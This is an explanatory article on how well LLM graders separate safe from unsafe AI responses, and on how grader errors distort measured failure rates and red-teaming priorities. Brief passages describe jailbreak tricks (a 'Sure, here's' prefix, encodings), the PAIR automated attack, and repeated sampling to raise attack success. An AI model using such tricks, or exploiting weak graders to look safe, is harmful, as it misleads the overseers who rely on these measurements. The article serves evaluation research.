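# How well automated graders tell good AI responses from bad ones, and where to aim red-teaming

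## Graders, repeated samples and red-teaming

Testers use automated safety evaluation to estimate how often an AI model behaves badly without paying people to read everything it writes. A tester sends the model a set of prompts, and a second system, the *grader*, scores or labels each response. The grader is usually another large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers also call graders judges, autoraters or evaluators.

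*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change a model's measured safety, describes LLM graders as the default method for assessing open-ended output. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) name three parts of safety work that rely on these graders: fixed benchmarks, automated red-teaming (an automatic search for prompts that make a model misbehave) and the filters that screen a live product's answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers use the resulting numbers to compare models and make release decisions. A grader's errors can therefore lead developers to make the wrong decision.

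### From prompts to a failure rate

A hypothetical tester wants to know how often a chatbot will help someone commit fraud, so she writes 40 prompts that ask for such help in different ways. These prompts form one *category*, a group that shares a type of harm or attack. A full test would have other categories, such as harassment and weapons. She sends each prompt to the chatbot five times, in separate conversations, and gets 200 responses, each of which is called a *sample*.

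She gives the grader the samples and a rubric, which is a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. That definition comes from *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of building such a grader. The simplest did best overall. It uses a single prompt containing the instruction, a description of every score on the scale and the format for the answer, with slots for the original question and the response.

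StrongREJECT, a published rubric for grading responses to harmful requests, gives each response a score between 0 and 1, as described in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026). A refusal scores 0. For any other response, the grader rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and a formula rescales and averages the two ratings. For example, a response with ratings of 4 and 3 scores (4 + 3 − 2)/8, or 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a successful attack.

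With such a threshold, the grader flags some responses and passes the rest. The share it flags is the *measured failure rate*. The share that is actually bad is the *true failure rate*, which the tester does not know.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, did the same on a much larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Then 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the responses, a 5% sample, which implies a total of about 60,000.

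### Why one prompt yields different responses

An LLM writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a list of likely continuations. The temperature setting controls how often it draws the less likely ones. NAAIMES warns that outputs still differ from run to run even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

A prompt therefore has a *probability* of drawing a bad response, and a single response reveals little about that probability. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put 100 malicious prompts to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and drew 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 settings. The share of single responses that the grader flagged stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while more of them went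 from practically no chance of success to a small one.

Even a small chance of a bad response adds up over repeated samples. If each response to a prompt has an independent probability p of being bad, at least one of K responses is bad with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. They also tested repeated sampling on Llama 2 with a list of 50 harmful requests. Their LLM grader flagged nothing in the baseline, which used the requests' original wording, but when they drew 100 responses to each request, it flagged at least one response for half of the requests.

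It is unclear how many of those were real failures. Some of the output was incoherent or off topic, and nobody had checked this grader against human labels. False alarms also become more likely with more responses. Even a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate, independent across responses, would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses.

### Why graders replaced most human reading

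The main reason is the time and money that human grading takes. In a small pilot by Dev and colleagues, three research assistants each took about four hours to grade 48 answers to biology questions, or five minutes an answer. At that pace, one person would need about 5,000 hours to grade a collection the size of IndicSafe's. The best RAND grader was at least as accurate as the nonexperts in the pilot, on both school essays and biology answers, and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The pilot had only three people per task and did not cover harmful content. For harmful content, Dev and colleagues used human-labelled responses from HarmBench, a public collection on subjects such as cybercrime and harassment. The same grader's scores on those responses differed from the human scores by about a tenth of the scale on average.

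Cheaper automatic methods exist, but they are unreliable. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of one model's responses to requests in less common languages and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Keyword matching would count those translations as successful attacks.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* cites reports that LLM graders agree with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended text, but also that they favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own model.

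### What red-teaming adds

A fixed test set gives every model the same prompts, which makes results comparable, but it covers only what its designers thought of. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures, in which people or other models try prompts and adjust them based on the responses. Much of this work looks for *jailbreaks*, changes to the prompt or settings that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The change can be as simple as telling the model to begin its response with "Sure, here's", or rewriting the request in a computer encoding.

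Chouldechova and colleagues describe one use of red-teaming as an "existence proof", in which a single bad example is enough to show that a weakness exists. But testers increasingly want a number from red-teaming, usually the *attack success rate*, which is the measured failure rate under adversarial prompts. This rate normally counts harmful requests rather than individual attempts. A request counts as a success if the grader flags at least one of the responses the attacker was allowed to collect, so the rate rises when the attacker is allowed to collect more.

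An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that had reported success rates of 89% for one attack on Llama 2 and 31% for another. The 89% was based on the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% on a single response. In their own experiment, they sent 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and reached 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison on that model had scored 88%, with a different grader.

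In automated red-teaming, the grader also influences which prompts are tried next. In PAIR, one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran, one model rewrites the prompt, the target model answers, and a grader judges the answer. Depending on that judgment, the run either ends or continues with another rewrite that takes the judgment into account.

### Checking the grader

To find out how good a grader is, a tester needs *reference labels*, verdicts that she treats as true. They can come from people, a stronger model or an objective test such as running code. Suppose people have labelled all 200 responses in the fraud example and found 40 bad.

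| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Good responses | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of bad responses that the grader flags, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. *Specificity* is the share of good responses that it passes, here 152 of 160, or 0.95. *Youden's J* is their sum minus one, here 0.70. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that flags good and bad responses at the same rate has a J of 0.

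The measured failure rate is 38 out of 200, or 19%, against a true rate of 20%. That looks like an excellent result, but it comes from ten misses and eight false alarms that nearly cancel. The general rule, which Collot and colleagues give, is:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The same grader gives a failure rate of 8.5% for a model that fails 5% of the time, and 40% for a model that fails half the time. It also shrinks differences between models, because the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J, so a fall in the true rate from 20% to 10% appears as a fall from 19% to 12%.

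A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true rate from the observed one. In the example, (0.19 + 0.95 − 1)/0.70 gives the true 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled responses to make this correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction, which divides by J, becomes unstable when J is small.

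Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for J. The grader in the table is right on 182 of 200 responses, or 91%, but a grader that passed everything would be right on 80% and have a J of 0. Collot and colleagues give a case from Meta with 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% were violations. One grader caught 76% of the violations and had a J of 0.61. Another caught 57% and had a J of 0.49, yet its accuracy was higher, at 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses.

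All of these figures depend on where the threshold sits. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold if the grader gives scores and not just flags. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad response scores worse than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5. With flags alone, we can still calculate it from the table. The 40 bad and 160 good responses form 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one bad and one good response. The grader orders 4,560 pairs correctly and 80 incorrectly, and ties on the other 1,760. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, the AUROC is 0.85.

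### Repeatability, agreement and discrimination

Calling a grader "reliable" may mean that it gives the same response the same grade each time, that it agrees with people on average, or that it separates good responses from bad ones on a particular prompt or in a particular category. A grader can be reliable in one of these senses but not in another.

Repeatability is the easiest property of a grader to check, because it only requires grading the same response again and seeing whether the score changes. This variation is called *regrading noise*, and Dev and colleagues kept it low by running their graders at temperature zero. But a grader that passes every response is also perfectly repeatable, and its verdicts are worthless for telling good responses from bad ones.

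*ShellBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday tasks, provides a recent example of average agreement. An LLM grades 90 of its 100 tasks. Annotators made 290 of the same pass-or-fail decisions without seeing the grader's verdicts. They reached a consensus on 278, and the grader agreed with them on 250 of those (89.9%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa this way because it measures consistency between two raters and can fall towards zero when bad responses are rare, even if the grader catches them well.

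In ShellBench, the grader failed 64 of the 76 decisions that the annotators failed and passed 186 of the 202 that they passed, which gives a sensitivity of 0.84, a specificity of 0.92 and a J of 0.76. On the safety criteria alone, agreement was about the same, at 90%, but sensitivity fell to 10 out of 13 and J to 0.69. Thirteen safety failures are far too few to conclude that the grader is weaker on safety, and a reader could not tell from the headline figure of 89.9% that there were so few. The annotators' sample was also stratified by the grader's own verdicts, which can distort both sensitivity and specificity.

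A grader's *discrimination*, meaning how reliably it scores bad responses worse than good ones, has to be checked where the grader will be used. IndicSafe's grader had an average kappa of 0.64 across harm categories, but it could have done much worse in one of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes high agreement between strong models and people on general quality, but reports reliability problems when the same kind of grader scores responses to adversarial attacks. Pooling results across prompts can also mislead. A grader that scored every response about explosives worse than every response about tax fraud might earn a high AUROC without being able to tell good from bad among five answers to the same question.

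### Scarce attempts and scarce labels

A *red-teaming budget* consists of attempts, computing, staff hours and human labels, and testers have too little of all of them. Labels for failures are especially hard to get. As Collot and colleagues note, safety violations are rare and therefore costly to collect, and nobody knows which responses are violations until someone has labelled them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having an LLM rate every response and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of response where the LLM predicts human ratings badly. That is sensible, but the tester first needs human labels to find out which kinds those are.

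Without them, the obvious guide is the measured failure rate in each category, but that rate comes from the grader whose quality is in doubt. If the grader misses most failures in a category, the category looks safe and gets fewer of the attempts and labels that would have exposed the mistake. Official guidance is of little help so far. NAAIMES tells testers to validate graders against human judgements on a representative sample, but excludes red-teaming from its scope. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

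Repeated sampling also lets the tester measure the *spread*, the standard deviation of the grader's scores across the samples for one prompt, without human labels. A narrow spread can mean that the responses are much alike or that the grader fails to distinguish them.

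## What the spread of scores on one prompt shows

Five responses to the same fraud prompt might score 8, 3, 7, 5 and 2 on a ten-point scale. Some of that variation comes from differences between the responses, and some comes from the grader, which might give the same response an 8 one time and a 7 the next. A simple model of a score shows how to separate the two.

### From a score to a variance

For the responses to one prompt, each score has three parts:

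score = prompt average + slope × quality + regrading noise

The *prompt average* is the average score of this model's responses to this prompt. *Quality* is how much better or worse a response is than the average response to the same prompt. In this section, a higher score means a better response. The *slope* is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one unit. A grader that ignores quality has a slope of 0. Regrading noise averages to zero over many gradings.

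The variance across samples is the square of the spread. The prompt average is the same for every sample, so it adds no variance. Multiplying quality by the slope multiplies the variance of quality by slope². The noise is independent of quality, so its variance is simply added on. If the grader scores each response m times and the tester averages the results, the noise variance falls to 1/m of its original size. Therefore:

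variance across samples = slope² × quality variance + noise variance / m

The slope and the quality variance appear only as a product, so the spread alone can't separate them. A grader with a slope of 2 and responses that differ little in quality can produce the same spread as a grader with a slope of 0.5 and responses that differ a lot. Drawing more samples doesn't help distinguish these cases. Squaring the slope also removes its sign, so a grader that consistently prefers the worse response can have the same spread as one that prefers the better response.

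To estimate the slope itself, a tester needs reference labels. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, split both the grader's scores and a set of reference scores into a prompt average and a deviation from it, then regressed the grader's deviations on the reference deviations. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader, 5,000 prompts from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, and scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the slope was 0.18. If a response's reference score was 0.5 above the average for its prompt, the grader would thus be expected to score it only about 0.09 above its own average for that prompt. Random errors in the reference scores pull the slope towards zero, so the grader may have been somewhat better than 0.18 suggests.

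### Separating the noise by regrading

The noise term is the only part that a tester can measure without labels. Suppose the grader scores the five fraud responses a second time, giving these pairs of scores: 8 and 7, 3 and 4, 7 and 7, 5 and 6, 2 and 2. For each response, half the squared difference between its two scores estimates the noise variance. The five estimates are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and their average is 0.3.

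The averages for the five responses are 7.5, 3.5, 7, 5.5 and 2, and their variance is about 5.43. Because each average comes from two gradings, this variance includes half of the noise variance, or 0.15. Subtracting 0.15 leaves about 5.28, which estimates slope² × quality variance. Almost all of this variation would reappear if the grader scored the responses again.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, use the same subtraction with five different graders instead of repeated gradings by one. Their remainder therefore also includes disagreements between graders about particular responses, which are not regrading noise. They note that large noise can make the result negative, and they follow the convention of setting such estimates to zero.

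Three hypothetical prompts show why the spread of scores should be read alongside the grader's noise. The grader has scored each sample once on a ten-point scale, and the tester has separately measured how much scores vary when the same sample is regraded.

| | Spread | Regrading noise (standard deviation) | Total variance | Noise variance | Repeatable share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
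| Prompt A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.00 | 0.36 | 91% |
| Prompt B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 27% |
| Prompt C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.00 | 3.61 | 10% |

Prompts A and C have the same spread, but a second round of grading would leave A's ranking largely intact and reshuffle most of C's. Prompt B's spread is narrow and mostly noise. If the grader scored every response five times and the tester averaged the scores, the repeatable share of the variance would rise to 98% for A, 64% for B and 35% for C, so most of C's variance would still be noise.

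The repeatable share depends on the responses as well as on the grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a single-author study from Oxford, shows this with KR-20, a statistic for how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of responses. In simulations where the grader was always wrong on 4.72% of its yes-or-no verdicts, the average KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the responses became more varied. On 180 real verdict lists, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a KR-20 of 0.5223. The error-free reference verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5231, so a perfect grader would have scored about the same as Haiku.

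The same problem affects reliability figures from studies of repeated grading. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score each response 50 times and calculated the share of variance due to differences between responses. But he had deliberately chosen good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the graders had little variation to detect. A tester can't apply the share from that collection, or any other, to her fraud prompts.

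### Why repeatable scores can still be wrong

Regrading detects only the errors that change from one grading to the next. A grader that gave one point for every hundred words and ignored everything else would score five responses of 200, 400, 500, 700 and 900 words at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The spread would be 2.7, the regrading noise zero and the repeatable share 100%, but the scores would contain no information about quality unless length correlated with it.

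In safety testing, shorter responses are often better, because refusals are usually short and harmful answers are usually long. A grader that penalised length could therefore appear accurate on prompts that draw a mix of refusals and harmful answers. It would fail on prompts where the model always answers at length and only some of the answers are dangerous.

Landesberg's data include a mild version of this problem. He adjusted the scores of five graders using response length as an extra input. The adjustment broke many ties, but agreement with the reference on which of two responses was better fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

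Real graders also have stable biases unrelated to length. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, compared ten runs of one grader with single runs of three different graders. On a measure of how faithful answers were to their sources, the standard deviation was 0.043 across the repeated runs and 0.100 across the different graders. On another measure, the figures were 0.054 and 0.221. If each grader gives nearly the same scores every time but the graders still disagree with one another, at least some of them must be consistently wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay graders, used human scores to reach a similar conclusion, that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

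That audit also found that between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated gradings came from the temperature setting of 0.7. A tester can therefore make her grader look more repeatable by lowering the temperature. But the temperature hardly affected the graders' overall severity, which changed by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale between temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

Zhu recommends reference labels for any claim about a grader's accuracy. To test whether verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions, he recommends varying the wording, because repeated gradings under one fixed instruction measure only the randomness in the grader's text generation. Varying the wording takes few resources and no labels. It exposes errors caused by one phrasing, but not a preference for long answers that persists under every phrasing.

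### What a narrow spread can mean

A narrow spread has at least five possible causes. Most tests that tell them apart use *planted responses*, which are responses of known quality that the tester inserts among the samples.

| Cause of the narrow spread | Test and result |
|---|---|
| All samples are good | A planted bad response scores clearly worse, and human readers find the samples good |
| All samples are bad | A planted good response scores clearly better, and human readers find the samples bad |
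| The samples are nearly identical | A comparison of the texts shows the same answer with minor changes |
| The grader cannot tell good from bad | Planted good and bad responses get similar scores, and paired comparisons do no better than chance |
| The scale is too coarse | Tied responses separate on a finer scale or in paired comparisons, in the order that human labels support |

The tests are needed even when the average score seems clear, as when five samples all score 9 or all score 2. A grader that gives nearly everything a 9 would also give five 9s on a prompt where every response was harmful.

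Planted responses should resemble the samples in length, style and subject, or the test will be too easy. In Landesberg's data, the grader picked the right response 98% of the time when it compared an ordinary response with a deliberately unhelpful one, but only 68% of the time when both came from ordinary systems, leaving ties aside. A grader that catches planted responses containing obvious abuse isn't completely useless, but it may still miss a dangerous step in an otherwise careful answer.

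The CyclicJudge results show how hard it is to identify a cause from scores alone. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, and had five models grade them from 1 to 10. The estimated variance between responses to the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.08 for GPT-5.2. It was zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose residual variances were 0.66 and 0.83. Zhu and colleagues attribute this pattern to stronger models producing more uniform output.

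That may be right, but there are other explanations. The stronger models' answers averaged between 8.6 and 8.8, and one grader gave the Gemini answers an average of 9.88 out of 10, which leaves almost no room for a better answer to score higher. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats scores as unbounded and can therefore give misleading results near the ends of the scale. The graders may also have missed real differences. Comparing the response texts would have tested uniformity more directly.

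A coarse scale hides differences. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models the grader's impression of a response as the response's true quality plus some noise. Cut-off points then convert this impression to a whole number. If impressions of 3.6 and 4.4 both fall in the band for a score of 4, the spread is zero even though the grader has detected a difference.

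One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Reporting the most likely score gives both a 4, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with a finer scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, the share of response pairs whose scores conflicted with a direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. The method requires access to the grader's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

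Asking for a score out of 100 may help less, because the grader may use only some of the scale. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 gave only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100. A finer scale also increases the noise along with the real differences between responses, so the tester can't interpret a larger spread in points without regrading the responses and recalculating the repeatable share.

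Paired comparison, in which the grader sees two responses at once and picks the better one, can reveal differences that the scores miss. Landesberg applied it to 3,662 pairs that had tied scores but different reference scores. GPT-5 chose a winner in 98% of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so the grader could often tell the responses apart despite their tied scores. However, the order of the responses can bias the choice. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o mini preferred the response it saw first on 21 of 29 questions. Testers should run each comparison in both orders and check the winners against some human labels, because a grader forced to choose will pick a winner even when the responses are equally good.

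### Pass/fail scores

Many safety graders only pass or flag a response. If we score a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of responses flagged. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the grader flags half of the responses and drops to zero when it flags all or none. Even with a perfect grader, then, a prompt on which the model always fails has the same spread as one on which it never fails. The measured failure rate distinguishes the two only if the grader works.

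Rare failures are also easy to miss, so zero spread over ten samples is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. If a prompt draws a bad response 5% of the time, the chance that ten independent samples are all good is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 59 samples. If the grader catches only three quarters of bad responses and never flags good ones, the chance of ten passes rises to about 68%.

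With binary verdicts, the slope in the model is Youden's J, the flag rate among bad responses minus the flag rate among good ones. If a prompt has a true failure rate of 20%, the grader from the earlier fraud example (sensitivity 0.75, specificity 0.95, J = 0.70) flags 19% of responses, so the variance of its verdicts is 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.154. Real differences in quality account for J² × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.078, which is about half of that variance, and misses and false alarms account for the rest.

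If this grader always gives the same response the same verdict, regrading will show that 100% of the variance in its verdicts is repeatable, but only about 51% of that variance reflects whether the responses are actually bad. The tester would need labels to find this out.

### How many samples a spread needs

Estimates of spread from a handful of samples are very imprecise. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation depends only on the number of samples:

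| Samples per prompt | Interval, as a multiple of the estimated spread |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 |

An estimated spread of 1.0 from five samples could therefore reflect a true spread of 0.6 to 2.9. If a tester ranks 40 prompts by such estimates, much of the ranking will be luck. The uncertainty is an even bigger problem when she subtracts the noise. For prompt C, she wants the 0.39 left after subtracting 3.61 from the variance of 4.00, but if she estimated that variance from five samples, its interval would run from about 1.4 to 33.

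Real scores are bounded and often bunch up at one end of the scale, so these intervals are only a rough guide. The worst case is a run of identical scores, because the estimated spread is zero and the interval therefore has zero width. For pass/fail verdicts, the tester should calculate an interval for the failure rate instead.

Pooling prompts takes fewer samples than drawing 50 for each. With 40 prompts and five samples per prompt, the average variance within prompts has 160 degrees of freedom, and the interval for the pooled spread narrows to between 0.90 and 1.12 times the estimate. The pooled spread describes a category reasonably well if its prompts have similar spreads. But it can hide a few prompts with no spread among many with a wide one, so prompts at the extremes are still worth sampling more.

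### The same quantity in training

AI developers already rely on the spread of scores when they train models. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces several responses to a prompt, a *reward model* or a fixed rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If all the responses score the same, the scores provide no basis for making one more likely than another.

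Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the spread of scores in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across a model's possible responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. They prove that when this variance is low, training is slow no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance, so a thousandfold drop in average variance raises it tenfold.

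In their main experiment, the researchers treated one reward model's scores as the true scores and trained five other reward models to imitate it. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. After putting all scores on a common scale, they used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The perfectly accurate reward model had a variance of 0.11, and the five imitations had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The imitations ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses correctly, yet less accurate reward models raised the true score faster than the perfectly accurate one did.

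After one pass through the training data, the gain in the true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. It correlated more strongly with the average of the two, at 0.94. The exact values matter little because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to separate accuracy from variance.

High variance alone was not enough. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true scores did not rise correspondingly. Similarly, a grader's scores can be widely spread and repeatable but wrong.

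A grader that scores every response between 6.0 and 6.5 but ranks them perfectly gives a weak training signal, yet it has an AUROC of 1 and would make an excellent safety grader with the right threshold. Razin and colleagues similarly note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing the best of several responses. Evaluation depends on whether the gaps between the responses' scores exceed the noise and follow the true order.

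They also show that the same reward model can have a high variance with one language model and a low variance with another, because the two produce different responses. A tester who measured the spread of her grader's scores on last year's chatbot therefore needs to measure it again on the new one.

Some training systems discard prompts whose responses all score alike. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, draws 16 responses to each maths problem and checks the answers by rule. It compares each score with the average for the group, so a group of identical scores provides no training signal. DAPO removes these groups and keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full. When this step was added to DAPO's other improvements, the model's score on a 2024 maths competition rose from 42 to 50. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes a similar filter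 for scores that are not just right or wrong, which keeps a group only if the variance of its scores exceeds a threshold.

Later studies have found drawbacks to the filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed number of responses per problem, the filter is most likely to discard the hardest problems. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of getting 16 wrong answers and being discarded. The paper proposes drawing more responses to hard problems instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) attributes the largest share of DAPO's accuracy gain to the filter, but shows mathematically that on hard problems the filter strengthens the signal from wrong answers more than the signal from right ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found in its experiments that the filter held back further progress once accuracy had peaked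 and required considerably more computing.

Discarding such prompts would be a worse mistake in safety testing. DAPO's rule compares answers with known solutions, so 16 identical scores mean 16 right answers or 16 wrong ones. With an LLM grader, identical scores can also mean that the grader missed every failure. A tester who dropped every prompt with identical scores could lose some that always fail, many that rarely fail, and those where the grader gives good and bad responses the same score. It would be better to follow Reinforce-Ada and draw more samples for prompts where the first few show no difference in score.

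### Sorting prompts by spread

The tests can run in order of cost, with grader calls before human labels:

1. Draw at least ten samples per prompt. Have the grader score each sample twice in separate calls, with the same settings as in the real evaluation.
2. Estimate the noise variance from the differences between the paired scores, pooled over the category. For each prompt, subtract half of it from the variance of the samples' average scores. The remainder is the repeatable variance.
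3. Where the spread is wide but mostly noise, as on prompt C, clarify the rubric or average more gradings, and then repeat the calculation.
4. Where the spread is wide and repeatable, as on prompt A, check whether the scores follow length or formatting. Have people label a few of the highest- and lowest-scoring samples without seeing the scores. If their verdicts don't follow the same order, the spread is not a sign of discrimination.
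5. Where the spread is narrow, read some of the samples. If they are nearly identical, one or two human labels will do for all of them. If they differ, insert planted good and bad responses that resemble them.
6. If the grader separates the planted responses, have people label a few samples to find out whether they are all good or all bad. If all are good, draw more samples to look for rare failures.
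7. If the grader doesn't separate the planted responses, try a finer scale and paired comparisons in both orders. If these also fail, stop using the grader's failure rate for that prompt and give the samples to another grader or to people.

How much a spread matters on a ten-point scale depends on how close the scores are to the threshold for a flag, so no single cut-off defines a "narrow" spread. A repeatable spread of 0.4 can matter if the average score is near the threshold, while a spread of 1.5 may change no verdicts if every sample scores far above it.

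## How a weak grader hides failures and misdirects a budget

When a grader misses most failures in one category, it also affects testing in other categories, because testers decide where to look next by comparing measured failure rates across categories. The grader's sensitivity and specificity determine how much each measured rate differs from the true one.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

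The formula for the measured rate in the fraud example adds the bad responses that the grader catches to the good ones that it flags by mistake. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a more useful form:

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

The first term is a floor, the share of responses the grader would flag even if the model never failed. Youden's J is how many points the measured rate rises when the true rate rises by one point.

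A hypothetical model is tested in three categories, A, B and C, that count equally. The grader has a specificity of 0.95 in all three, so it wrongly flags one good response in 20. It catches 90% of bad responses in A and B but only 15% in C.

| Category | Sensitivity | J | True rate | Measured rate | Bad responses caught, per 1,000 | Bad responses missed, per 1,000 | False alarms, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
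| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2% | 6.7% | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 20% | 22% | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 20% | 7% | 30 | 170 | 40 |

C looks about as safe as A, although the model fails ten times as often in C. More samples would hardly help. The tester would need more than 50,000 responses in each category for the 0.3-point gap between A and C to reach two standard errors, and she would then know only that C is slightly worse than A. If she investigates every category with a measured rate above 10%, she will investigate only B. C's measured rate would stay below 10% until the model failed more than half of the time in that category.

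The grader makes A and B look worse than they are and C look better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the true rate at which the error changes direction. For failure rates, this threshold is (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). A grader overstates true failure rates below the threshold and understates those above it. The threshold is 33% in A and B but 5.6% in C.

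Graders do sometimes have a J as low as 0.10. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on maths answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.09 on the same model's biology answers.

### What the average hides

Averages across the three categories could make the grader look accurate, even though it does poorly in C. The true failure rate averages 14% and the measured rate 11.9%, and the grader agrees with human labels on about 89% of responses. Agreement is about 95% in A and 94% in B but 79% in C, where a grader that passed every response would be right 80% of the time.

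The measured average can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a new version of the model fails half as often in B, at 10%, but twice as often in C, at 40%. The true average rises from 14% to 17.3%. The measured rate drops from 22% to 13.5% in B and rises only from 7% to 9% in C, so the measured average falls from 11.9% to 9.7%. The developer would wrongly report that the model had become safer.

Pooling the human labels used to check the grader causes a similar problem. With 1,000 responses per category, the grader catches 228 of 420 bad responses, so its pooled sensitivity is 0.54 and its pooled J is 0.49. Those figures correct the measured average to the true 14%. But applying them to each category separately gives 3.4% for A, 34% for B and 4.1% for C, so the tester would have the right total and still spend her budget in the wrong place.

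### Correcting the measured rate

With a separate sensitivity and specificity for each category, the tester can apply the correction from the fraud example to each one:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. For C, it gives (0.07 + 0.95 − 1)/0.10, or 20%.

The correction works well when J is high. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so J was 0.84. The correction changed measured rates of around 20% by less than a percentage point. It matters more for low rates. At the same sensitivity and specificity, it would lower a measured rate of 5% to about 2%.

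When J is small, dividing by it magnifies chance variation. One extra flag per 100 responses raises the corrected rate by 1.2 points in B and by 10 points in C. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, grows by the same factor of 1/J:

standard error of the corrected rate = √(m(1 − m)/n) / J

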